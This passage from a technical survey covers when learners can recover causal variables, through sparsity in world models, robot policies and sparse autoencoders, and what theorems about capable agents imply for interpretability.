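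The third environment is a grid game with keys, chests, food and a lamp. Volodin reports learned graphs for two cut-down versions. When the learner received only the player's position, it found two coordinates, each changed by its own pair of actions. It found a variable for health when the input also included a health bar. Training sometimes failed because the predictions never became accurate enough or the search got stuck. Even in the five-variable environment with a linear encoder, the learned graph sometimes had more arrows than necessary.

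The sparsest description of an environment can also differ from the natural one, and better training would not fix this. On a grid with two rows and two columns, the natural description has two coordinates and six arrows, because each coordinate depends on itself and on two of the four actions. Numbering the cells from 1 to 4 takes only five arrows, one from the cell number to itself and four from the actions. Volodin proves that a sufficiently complicated encoder can always pack the whole state into a single feature. On a large grid, it would be hard for a network of fixed size to compute rows and columns from cell numbers, so Volodin expects training to favor the two coordinates there. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude such packing in their theorems by fixing the number of variables and requiring a smooth, invertible mixing function.

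Volodin aimed to explain why agents act as they do, but the learned graphs show what an action changes in the game, not why the agent chose it.

### Variables an agent can control separately

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, look for variables that an agent can control one at a time. Their example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. Comparing flipping the power switch with leaving the lamp alone isolates the power variable, because the colour behaves the same way in both cases.

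The method applies this comparison to images. Let $a_0$ be the action of doing nothing, and suppose that action $a$ affects only the variable $s_j$. Then

$$\log\frac{p(x' \mid x, a)}{p(x' \mid x, a_0)} = \log\frac{p(s_j' \mid s, a)}{p(s_j' \mid s, a_0)},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are successive images and $s$ is the true state. Everything except the affected variable cancels, as in the interventional methods, but here the agent produces the comparison data itself. The learner estimates the ratio by training classifiers to recognise which action led to a given change.

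If a command pushes the robot and the ball to the right by one unit each, and both have noise of variance 1, the log ratio is $(r'-r)+(b'-b)-1$, which depends only on the sum of the positions. The learner would therefore find the sum, just as a learner that minimises the number of arrows would.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that component-wise recovery holds if every variable responds to some action in some situation and each action's learned effect appears in at most one learned coordinate. The second condition assumes that the solution is sparse. The training objective has no explicit sparsity penalty, but they conjecture that competition between the classifiers produces sparsity.

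The method recovered the controllable variables in pixel versions of three small games, Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey, and did better than the mechanism sparsity method of Lachapelle and colleagues. The score is based on predicting every true variable from each learned coordinate separately, which shows whether a coordinate mixes several variables.

The guarantee does not cover variables that no action affects, such as the tree in the scene with the robot and the ball. Yet the robot has to steer around the tree, and an engineer who wants to know why it swerved needs a variable that represents the tree.

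### How sparse are simulated robots?

Grid games have sparse rules by design. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked whether eight standard control tasks also have sparse dynamics. They used a differentiable simulator to calculate how each variable responds, one time step later, to a small change in any variable or motor command. If a response stayed at zero throughout a million steps of a trained agent's behaviour, they counted the corresponding causal arrow as missing.

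| Task | State variables | Missing arrows between them |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 8 | 0 of 64 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 0 of 16 |
| Turning an object with a finger (two tasks) | 6 | 0 of 36 in each |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 4 | 3 of 16 |
| Running cheetah | 18 | 17 of 324 |
| Running walker | 18 | 17 of 324 |
| Swimmer with six links | 16 | 30 of 256 |

Every arrow from a motor command was present in every task. For the pole on a cart, the version that Pandaram and colleagues analysed has all 20 possible arrows, although Volodin had expected a model with eight.

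The few missing arrows probably reflect symmetry. Where the cheetah stands on a flat track doesn't affect how it moves, so its horizontal position influences only itself, which accounts for all 17 of its missing arrows. Two such coordinates would account for the swimmer's 30. If that is right, then by the criterion of Lachapelle and colleagues, a learner could separate the cheetah's horizontal position, but the other 17 variables, which describe its posture and speeds, could all stay mixed together. The motor commands would not help, because each one affects every variable.

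This test is strict because it counts any influence above $10^{-12}$ as an arrow. A model that omitted very weak influences might be much sparser and still predict well, but the exact theorems would no longer apply to it.

Many arrows are also absent some of the time. Most variables affect each other while the finger touches the object, but many of those influences vanish when the object spins freely. In the cup task, the pattern depends on whether the string is taut. A pattern typically lasts for several steps and then switches abruptly. This is the contextual sparsity that Lachapelle and colleagues had no theorem for.

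Ordinary training does not reproduce these patterns. Pandaram and colleagues trained two-layer networks to predict the next state, and the networks' internal dependencies remained far denser than the simulator's, even when training included the correct dependencies as a target. A general penalty on dependencies made the networks sparser but their predictions worse.

World models that represent each object separately are better suited to causal links that change over time than Dreamer, which predicts its next internal state from the whole of the current one. They keep a vector for each object and can select, at every step, which other objects affect its next state. SPARTAN, which Lei, Schölkopf and Posner published in 2024, does this with a transformer whose attention links are either on or off and carry a sparsity penalty. In the resulting causal graph, an arrow from the robot to the ball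 can appear when they touch and disappear afterwards.

In such a model, however, the division into objects comes from the design of the representation. Sparsity only determines which objects interact, so the model's success would not show that sparsity can discover objects. An object's position, speed and colour can also stay mixed within its vector, so an engineer could learn that the tree influenced the robot's swerve but not which property of the tree did.

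### What skilled behaviour can hide

What a learner can recover also depends on how the agent behaves. If the robot has learned to dribble with the ball always exactly 10 centimetres ahead, one number describes both positions in every frame, and a learner can explain the footage without a separate variable for the ball. A clumsy robot that kept losing the ball would produce more informative data. Similarly, in Volodin's counter game, an agent that always raised the lowest counter and broke ties in a fixed order would make all five digits depend only on the step number.

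Skilled behaviour can also hide what actions do. Let the robot's position follow $r' = r + a + \text{noise}$, and suppose its controller always chooses $a = -r/2$ to bring it back to the centre. Three different models predict the next position equally well:

| Model | Prediction under the controller | Prediction for $r=0$, $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $r' = r + a$ (true) | $r/2$ | 1 |
| $r' = r/2$ | $r/2$ | 0 |
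| $r' = -a$ | $r/2$ | −1 |

In the second model, the command has no effect, and in the third, it has the opposite effect. Neither mistake can show up in the data until the robot does something its controller would not do.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, turn this into a theorem for latent variables that follow $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \text{noise}$, with everything Gaussian and an invertible mixing function. The learner predicts its own next representation, which must have a standard Gaussian distribution. It recovers the latent variables and the effects of actions, up to a rotation or reflection, if two quantities are positive:

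$$\gamma = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2, \qquad \rho = \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(a_t \mid z_t)]\big).$$

$R$ is the covariance of the predictable part of the next state, and $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a matrix. Each latent variable has variance 1, so each eigenvalue of $R$ is the predictable share of the variance in one direction.

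The condition on $\gamma$ prevents a learner from replacing a weakly predictable variable with a curved function of a more predictable one. If 90% of the variance is predictable for the robot's position and 30% for the ball's, a curved function of the robot's position could be up to 81% predictable. A learner might then gain more by using its second coordinate for that function than for the ball. With shares of 70% and 60%, the limit for curved functions is 49%, below both shares, so neither position would be replaced. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations errors changed smoothly as $\gamma$ passed through zero.

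The condition on $\rho$ requires every kind of action to vary even when the state is fixed. The controller $a=-r/2$ has $\rho=0$. Adding exploration noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises $\rho$ to $\sigma^2$, but a model with a small error on the agent's own behaviour can still have an error $1/\sigma^2$ times as large on more varied actions, or 100 times as large when $\sigma=0.1$. This factor comes from a model built to have this flaw, so a typical model may do better. In the experiments, models trained without exploration predicted the agent's usual behaviour accurately but were wrong about other actions. Planning improved sharply as exploration increased.

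Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) report a related result concerning a simulated arm with two joints in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* They study a training method that gives neighbouring frames similar representations while keeping the overall distribution Gaussian. They prove that it recovers independent Gaussian latent variables up to a rotation or reflection, and that no other distribution gives this guarantee within the class of processes they consider.

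They then trained image encoders on two sets of pictures of the arm. The joint angles in the first set were drawn from an isotropic Gaussian, and those in the second came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm.

| | Random joint angles | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best $R^2$ for the representation, predicted from the angles | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| $R^2$ for each angle, predicted from that representation | 0.95 on average | 0.80 and 0.78 |

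The encoder trained on the policy's data therefore still kept much of the information about the joints, but half of the variation in its representation was not a linear function of the joint angles. Plans made using that representation also took longer routes to their goals, whereas plans made using the encoder trained on random angles were about as good as plans made using the true angles.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pursuing a goal because, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, several assumptions failed at once. Under the policy, the angles were not Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and some angles wrapped around at the joint limits. They advise collecting training data with exploration that resembles an even random walk.

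Even the successful encoder might not have separate coordinates for the shoulder and elbow. A rotation can mix the two joints without lowering $R^2$, and neither of these theorems uses sparsity to undo that mixing.

### CausalWAM

*CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for sparsity in how actions depend on the state, whereas all the methods above look for structure in how the world changes. When a robot stacks one cube on another, its movement depends on the positions of the cubes and on whether the gripper is holding one. It doesn't depend on the tablecloth, which a model that predicts the video would also have to represent. This approach allows the dynamics to be as dense as the cheetah's, as long as each action depends on few variables.

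The learner receives demonstrations, which pair images with actions. The images are $o = f(s)$ and the actions are $a = \pi(s, \eta)$, where $s$ is the latent state, $f$ is an invertible mixing function, $\pi$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\eta$ is noise. Cheng and colleagues call the variables that enter $\pi$ action-relevant and the rest nuisance variables. A model can fit every demonstration and still compute its actions from coordinates that mix action-relevant variables (the cubes) with nuisance variables (the tablecloth). To rule this out, the training objective penalises arrows from latent variables to the individual components of an action, such as the hand's speed in each direction.

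The argument resembles the one for mechanism sparsity. Let $J_\pi$ be the matrix of rates at which the action numbers change with the true variables, and $J_{\hat\pi}$ the corresponding matrix for the learned model. By the chain rule,

$$J_{\hat\pi} = J_\pi\, P,$$

where $P$ contains the rates at which the true variables change with the learned coordinates. Under two non-degeneracy conditions, no learned model that fits the demonstrations can have fewer arrows than the true one. The first theorem states that if it also has no more, the two graphs are identical up to a reordering of the learned coordinates. $P$ then has zeros wherever an action-relevant variable would depend on a coordinate that the actions don't use. Because $P$ is invertible, the coordinates that the actions do use must be an invertible function of the action-relevant variables alone. This is the second theorem.

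The result is block recovery, meaning that the coordinates behind the actions contain everything about the cubes and gripper that matters for the movement, and nothing else. The remaining coordinates, however, may still contain information about the cubes.

The theorems require no interventions and make no assumptions about how the scene changes over time. The nuisance variables can be correlated with the relevant ones. But one non-degeneracy condition is demanding. If an action number depends on $k$ variables, there must be $k$ states in which it responds to them in linearly independent ways. Suppose the hand's speed depends only on the gap between the hand and the cube. Moving the cube 1 centimetre away then always has the same effect as moving the hand 1 centimetre back, so the condition fails. The sparsest model would use the gap as a single variable, with one arrow instead of two. The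 gap is a familiar concept, but the theorems were meant to recover the two positions.

Cheng and colleagues name the lack of component-wise recovery as their main limitation. However, an intermediate step of their proof goes further than their theorems and gives the rule for mechanism sparsity with the causal arrows reversed. Under the same conditions, the learner could separate the cube's position, the gripper's opening and the hand's height if each of three motors responded to a different pair of them.

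### Twenty variables, four of them relevant

Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with 20 latent variables, four of which determined the actions. The learner observed 100 numbers, and each action consisted of eight numbers. A linear layer computed the actions from 20 learned coordinates, with a penalty for using many of them. The researchers then kept the four coordinates with the largest weights and measured how well a linear predictor could recover the relevant variables from them.

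| Coordinates used | $R^2$ for the four relevant variables |
|---|---|
| All 20, trained without the penalty | 0.996 |
| Four selected, trained with the penalty | 0.996 |
| Four selected, trained without the penalty | 0.988 |
| Four selected from a variational autoencoder | 0.944 |
| Four chosen at random, trained without the penalty | 0.549 |

The selected coordinates should also contain no more information about the other 16 variables than the true block does. Even the true block predicts those variables to some extent, because some of them are correlated with the relevant four. In tests where a hidden setting with two to five values altered the nuisance variables, all 20 coordinates together predicted them better than the true block did, by 0.64 to 0.68 in $R^2$. The selected four differed from the true block by less than 0.01. Setting the selected coordinates to zero multiplied the error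 in the actions by about 55, while setting the other 16 coordinates to zero multiplied it by 1.7, so the action layer relied mostly, but not entirely, on the selected block.

The simulation doesn't satisfy the second theorem's conditions, although its results match the theorem's prediction. Each action number was a fixed weighted sum of the four variables, multiplied by a factor that varied with a hidden regime, so it always responded to the variables in the same proportions, which the theory rules out. A simpler explanation for the recovery is that eight almost noise-free sums are more than enough to determine four variables, so any four coordinates that reproduce the actions through a linear layer must carry the same information as those variables.

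The test was easy in other ways. Each latent variable had its own five observed numbers, whereas in a camera image the objects and the background share pixels. The researchers also used the true number of relevant variables when they selected coordinates. Training without the sparsity penalty already gave 0.988, so the penalty could improve it only slightly.

### From variables to image tokens

For the robot experiments, Cheng and colleagues modified Cosmos 3, an NVIDIA model that predicts video and generates actions. The model represents an image as tokens, each corresponding to a patch of it. The researchers added a router, an extra attention layer that passes information from the tokens to the actions. A penalty encourages each action to put most of its attention on 32 tokens. The original connections from the image to the actions remain in place.

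The average success rate on 17 simulated kitchen tasks, with 100 attempts at each, rose from 24% to 43%, with gains on 13 tasks and losses on four. A real robot arm also stacked cubes more often with the router than without it. The researchers then restricted what the trained policy could see on the four kitchen tasks where it did best. The table also includes results for the version without a router.

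| Task | Without router | Full policy | Selected tokens only | Equally many random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an item from sink to counter | 24% | 74% | 63% | 28% |
| Move an item from toaster to counter | 28% | 72% | 61% | 21% |
| Open a drawer | 25% | 70% | 59% | 33% |
| Open a mixer head | 30% | 69% | 58% | 16% |
| Average | 26.8% | 71.3% | 60.3% | 24.5% |

The selected tokens contain most of the information the policy needs for these tasks. Removing the other tokens still lowered performance by 11 percentage points, so the policy also used information from them. An engineer who inspected only the selected tokens would miss part of the basis for the policy's actions.

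Random tokens are a weak comparison because most of a kitchen image shows walls, worktops and cupboards, so a random selection will often miss the object the robot has to grasp. Almost any attention mechanism trained on the task should do better. Cheng and colleagues also compared the full system with a version that had neither the router nor the penalty, so the improvement may come from the extra attention layer rather than from sparsity. Testing a router trained without the penalty would have helped distinguish these explanations.

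The theorems don't apply to tokens either, because they concern latent variables such as a cube's position, while the penalty counts image patches. When the cube moves, its position is still the same variable, but different patches show the cube. A single patch also contains colour, lighting and part of the background. Because a transformer exchanges information between tokens, a token over the cube can also carry information about the tablecloth.

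In most of the frames shown, heat maps of the router's attention highlight the object being moved and its destination, though in some the attention spreads to the robot's arm and the wall. The maps show where in the image the policy found useful information, but not whether it used the cube's position, its colour or a blend of both. Success at the task doesn't show this either, because a policy can stack cubes well using a blend that people have no name for.

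## Finding concepts in networks that are already trained

CausalWAM applies its sparsity penalty during training. More often, engineers have a network trained without one and need a reason to expect causal variables inside it. Several theorems give part of that reason by showing that if an agent copes well with enough changes or enough goals, its behaviour must contain the information in a model of its surroundings.

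### Why a capable agent needs a world model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that sees some of the variables in a causal graph, makes a single decision and receives a reward. Local interventions then change the world by altering a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value. These interventions can also happen at random, with stated probabilities. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. They prove that, for almost all such tasks, the best decisions under all these changes determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that affect the reward.

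The proof relies on finding the point at which the best decision switches. Suppose a ball is hidden behind a screen, and a robot earns a reward for facing the side where the ball is. An outside observer wants to find $p$, the probability that the ball is on the right. The observer announces that with probability $q$ someone will move the ball to the left. The chance that it is on the right is then $(1-q)p$, so the best choice switches from right to left when this falls to one half. If the robot switches at $q=0.375$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. The observer can repeat the test with a fan fixed in two different positions, and if the switching point changes, the fan affects the ball.

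Even an imperfect agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model, as long as its average reward is always within a small amount $\delta$ of the best possible. The model's errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions.

The theorem requires good performance under changes to every variable in the environment, which is a demanding condition for any real agent. It also assumes that the decision doesn't influence the variables that determine the reward, so it doesn't cover a robot that pushes the ball. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be lifted, and Kori and Russo cite a later paper on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

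Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent acts repeatedly in an environment with finitely many states, all visible to it, where every state is reachable from every other. A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that on every goal of this depth, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then determine each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

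$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

An experimenter can extract the probability that a robot skids when it brakes on ice by giving the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. The agent can either sound its horn and then skid on at most $k$ of its next attempts to brake, or flash its lights and then skid on more than $k$. Its first action shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent switches from lights to horn as $k$ rises past about 30% of the number of attempts. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error in the extracted probability is at most 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.001, however, the error bound is nearly five times the probability, so the agent's policy may encode almost nothing about rare events.

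An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. The error shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

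Two papers weaken the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose at random and environments they see only in part. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi also proves that when an agent can't see everything, its memory must distinguish between histories that make clearly different outcomes likely in those tests.

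### What the theorems leave open

All these results take the variables or states as given. Richens and Everitt define their interventions on variables that already exist, and the 2025 theorem recovers a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. If each state is an arrangement of the robot and the ball, the table is the same whether we describe it by the two positions or by their sum and difference.

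The table also doesn't determine the direction of causal arrows within a time step. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a state has two parts, $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ causes $Y$ at the same moment. Almost any table of transition probabilities is compatible with either direction. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

The theorems also don't describe how a network stores its model, because they concern only behaviour. If one layer's output goes straight into a matrix multiplication, we can rotate that output and undo the rotation in the matrix. The new network behaves identically, but each of its activations may now blend several of the old ones, so we can't use any theorem about behaviour to distinguish the two networks. Nayebi reaches a similar limit. If agents keep no unnecessary distinctions, any two nearly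 perfect agents must distinguish the same situations, but their representations may still differ by an invertible recoding.

So a capable agent must have the information, but an engineer still has to find coordinates in which a person can read it. An agent can also lack information that its goals never required. If no goal depends on the tree's colour, these theorems don't imply that the agent represents that colour.

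### The sparse autoencoder and its dictionary

For networks that are already trained, researchers usually look for such coordinates with a sparse autoencoder. The version that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline replaces the penalty on feature strength with a fixed limit on the number of active features:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - (Dz + b)\rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in } z.$$

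Here $x$ is the activation vector, $z$ is the code that an encoder computes from it, $b$ is a constant, and each column of the dictionary $D$ is the direction of one feature. In their main language-model test, $x$ has 768 numbers, the dictionary has 4,096 directions and $k$ is 40.

The dictionary is larger than the layer because networks seem to represent more features in a layer than it has numbers, which they can do if few features occur together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows this in a toy network that must pass 32 features through eight numbers. When each feature was absent 95% of the time, the network represented 22 of them well and dropped the ten least important.

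This is activation sparsity, and it places no limit on causal arrows. A feature can depend on everything in the previous layer and still rarely be active. The objective also can't use the way one state leads to the next, because its value stays the same when the recorded activations are shuffled.

A good reconstruction with few active features doesn't determine the dictionary. Suppose a layer has two numbers and its activation is $(2,1)$. With the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the code is 2 and 1. With $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, it is about 2.12 and 0.71. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activation exactly. If the activations fill the plane and we allow $k=2$ active features, the objective doesn't favor either pair. If every activation instead lies on one of the two axes and $k=1$, the sparsity constraint matches the data, so two directions can reproduce all the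 activations only if they lie along the axes.

Even a known dictionary may not determine which features are active. If it contains all four directions, $(2,1)$ still has two exact codes. More generally, Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that meets the same error limit but activates different features on some inputs.

Their positive theorem compares two sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same data. The two must agree approximately on both the dictionary and the codes, up to the order and sign of the features, if these conditions hold:

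- Both have a small reconstruction error.
- Features that occur in the data have sufficiently distinct directions. Take all the features active on either of two random inputs. For any code $z$ that uses only those features, $\lVert Dz\rVert^2$ must lie between $(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$ and $(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$.
- Features occur in varied combinations and strengths. No two of them always appear together, for example.

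The dictionary with four directions fails the second condition when two inputs can together activate all four, because some combinations of the directions cancel to zero.

Nelson and colleagues then trained several sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small language model, changing only the random seed. They matched the features from each pair of runs and measured how closely the runs agreed, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement.

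| Version | Reconstruction error | Agreement of directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Features may be negative | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| The same, with a penalty on similar directions | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same, with a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

With 40 active features, an overlap of 0.4 means two runs share about 23 of them on a typical input. The version with the lowest reconstruction error was also the least stable. On artificial data from a known random dictionary, the same version had almost no error and an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues therefore suspect that training, not the design of the encoder, is the obstacle on real activations.

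Agreement between runs is a minimum requirement. If two runs produce different features, they can't both have found the unique correct set, but two runs can agree on features that match no human concept.

### Recovering latent variables from a classifier

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when the true latent variables can be recovered from a network's activations. In the case relevant here, an image's latent variables $z$ determine its label probabilities through a smaller set of weighted sums, $A^*z$. If the network has enough units and reaches the best possible classification loss, the part of its activations that affects the labels is a linear function of $z$, $Az$.

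Knowing $Az$ is not normally enough to recover $z$, because $z$ has more entries than $Az$. It is enough if at most $k$ latent variables are active at once and $A^*$ satisfies the spark condition, which requires every set of $2k$ columns of $A^*$ to be linearly independent. If $A^*$ mapped two different vectors of latent variables to the same result, it would map their difference to zero. That difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so the spark condition rules this out. Zhou and Klindt prove that the learned matrix $A$ inherits the property.

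In simulations, a method that received the true latent variables during training recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which did not receive them, reached an MCC of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, and its score fell noticeably as more variables were active together. If the layer has too few units for the sums that the labels depend on, the best network generally distorts the latent variables nonlinearly, and the guarantee no longer holds.

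This explains why sparse autoencoders might work for concepts that are usually absent, such as a particular person or animal. It doesn't help much with the positions in the robot scene, which are all active in every frame. Zhou and Klindt say that whether real data has a true sparse process behind it is perhaps a philosophical question.

### Learning from differences

Differences between inputs can be sparse even when the inputs are not. In two frames where only the ball has moved, the robot's position has a value in both, but its change is zero. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, use this idea in the sparse shift autoencoder. Their data are pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, such as social media posts and the replies to them. If $\delta$ is the difference between the language model's activations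 for the two texts, the method solves

$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - q(r(\delta))\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta)\rVert_0 \le \beta,$$

where $r$ turns the difference into changes in concepts, $q$ turns those changes back into activations, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries. In practice, the researchers limit the total size of the changes instead, because a count has no useful gradient.

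The guarantee assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that activations are a linear function of the concepts. It also requires the concepts that change to have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the layer has dimensions. This is much weaker than requiring invertibility for every concept in the language, because the unchanged concepts cancel. If the changes are varied enough to span all the changing concepts, a perfect fit recovers those concepts up to linear mixing. With more assumptions about which concepts change and a suitable limit $\beta$, sparsity reduces the remaining ambiguity to reordering and rescaling. Each column of $q$ is then a steering vector, which an engineer can add to the activations to change one concept.

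Joshi and colleagues tested the method on activations from the language model Llama-3.1, using partly artificial and real text, and report that it steered single concepts accurately. Success still depends on how the concepts change in the pairs. If two concepts always change by equal amounts, in the same direction half the time and in opposite directions the other half, the sparsest description uses their sum and difference, as it did for the robot and the ball.

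The assumption resembles the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, but it counts the concepts that differ rather than the mechanisms that changed. If a change of topic makes a text angrier, both topic and anger count, although only one mechanism may have changed. The method doesn't recover a causal arrow between topic and anger.

### The concepts that change behaviour

Steering vectors cover every concept that varies in the data, whether or not it affects the behaviour an engineer cares about. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues start with that behaviour. In their example, a language model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

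The method assumes that the probability of each class $c$ is proportional to $\exp(w_c \cdot z)$, where $z$ is the list of concepts and $w_c$ is a list of weights. It also assumes that for each concept there is a pair of classes where changing that concept alone can move some example from the first class to the second, and changing any other single concept cannot. In the salary example, gender separates the two classes of accountants, and occupation separates lawyers from painters.

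Training a small layer on top of the language model to predict the class recovers the concepts up to linear remixing and a constant. A further term looks for pairs of examples from two classes whose codes differ in only one coordinate. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under both assumptions, this reduces the ambiguity to reordering and rescaling. They tested it first on artificial data with known concepts, where the scores are MCCs:

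| Mixing function | Number of concepts | Autoencoder | Autoencoder that also predicts behaviour | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear, sparse | 2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Nonlinear, dense | 2 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Linear | 3 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Nonlinear, sparse | 3 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Nonlinear, dense | 3 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The DCI score was 0.89 for the full method and 0.54 for the autoencoder that predicts behaviour, even though the gap in the last row looks small.

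The tests on text used DistilBERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B. For the salary task, Goyal and colleagues used real biographies but generated the yes-or-no behaviour themselves from gender and occupation. The task therefore tests whether the method can find those concepts in a language model's activations, not whether the model uses them to answer. A case study of refusals used Llama's own behaviour, but nobody knows the true concepts behind it.

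The second assumption can easily fail for refusals. A model might refuse only when the topic is dangerous and the user asks for instructions. Changing either concept would then turn a refusal into an answer, so neither is the only concept that separates refusals from answers. Dividing the behaviour into finer classes might help, but someone has to choose those classes.

### Scores that misleading features can pass

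Most work on sparse autoencoders has no such guarantee and judges features by how well people can describe them. In a common automated test, a language model writes a description of a feature, and researchers score how well the description predicts where the feature is active in new text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a control experiment in which Heap and colleagues applied such tests to networks with random weights. In several settings, the overall scores were similar to those for trained networks. A likely reason is that text has structure of its own. Even a random network receives the same input each time the word "ball" appears, so a feature that detects the word can get a good description even though the network has learned nothing.

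Edits to single features can also have unintended effects. In their 2026 paper on causality and interpretability, Joshi and colleagues cite work by Mueller and colleagues on how such edits are limited when one direction blends several concepts. Replacing an activation $h$ with its reconstruction causes another problem, because it removes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that researchers can avoid this by adding only the intended change,

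$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the codes before and after the edit.

Bal, an independent researcher, audits features that seem to match a known concept. The audit uses the toy network with 22 well-represented features and trains two sparse autoencoders on its activations, one good and one deliberately poor. A true feature counts as recovered if some dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with its direction. Bal then presents each true feature alone and checks whether the matching dictionary feature activates. If it never does, Bal calls that dictionary feature causally inert.

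The good autoencoder recovered all 22 features, but two were inert, although their similarity to the true directions was above 0.999. The poor one recovered 18, of which three were inert. (The figure of 77% in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run and counts every matched pair, most of which fell below the 0.90 threshold.)

The inert features arose because the toy network had stored some pairs of features along the same line in opposite directions. The autoencoder learned one direction for each line, and its encoder discarded negative values, so the dictionary feature was active for only one member of the pair and couldn't be used to monitor the other. It could still be used to steer the other. Forcing it to a negative value in the good autoencoder raised the output for the missing feature more than 200 times as much as it changed the average of the others. The versions by Nelson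 and colleagues that allow negative values should avoid this failure.

Bal also tested a published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of those was inert. One dictionary feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Seven features are too few to estimate a rate for real language models, and Bal had to estimate the concepts' directions from example sentences.

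### From correlation to counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort such findings using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its rungs are association (what occurs together), intervention (the effect of a change), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

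| Evidence | Rung | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Association | Someone can decode refusal from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| A description predicts when a feature is active | Association | The description distinguishes active from inactive contexts | The feature plays that role in the computation |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervention | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the model's refusal mechanism |
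| A certain change would have made the model refuse one request that it answered | Counterfactual | The change would have worked in that case | The change would work for other requests |

Even a successful intervention can suggest the wrong mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which a direction combines two components of the activations, one that correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output, and another that affects the output but is normally dormant. Editing the activations along this direction transfers the signal from the first component to the second, which changes the answer through a route the network didn't use before. An intervention can also make a feature look unused when the network does use it, because another pathway may replace the feature once it is removed.

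The theorems about capable agents reach the intervention rung. Nayebi proves that they can't generally reach counterfactuals, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose a robot slips half the time whichever way it turns. In one world, the ice makes either both turns fail or neither. In another, exactly one turn would fail each time. Experiments give the same results in both worlds, because the robot can turn only one way at a time. But when it slips on a left turn, it would also have slipped on a right turn in the first world, and would not have in the second.

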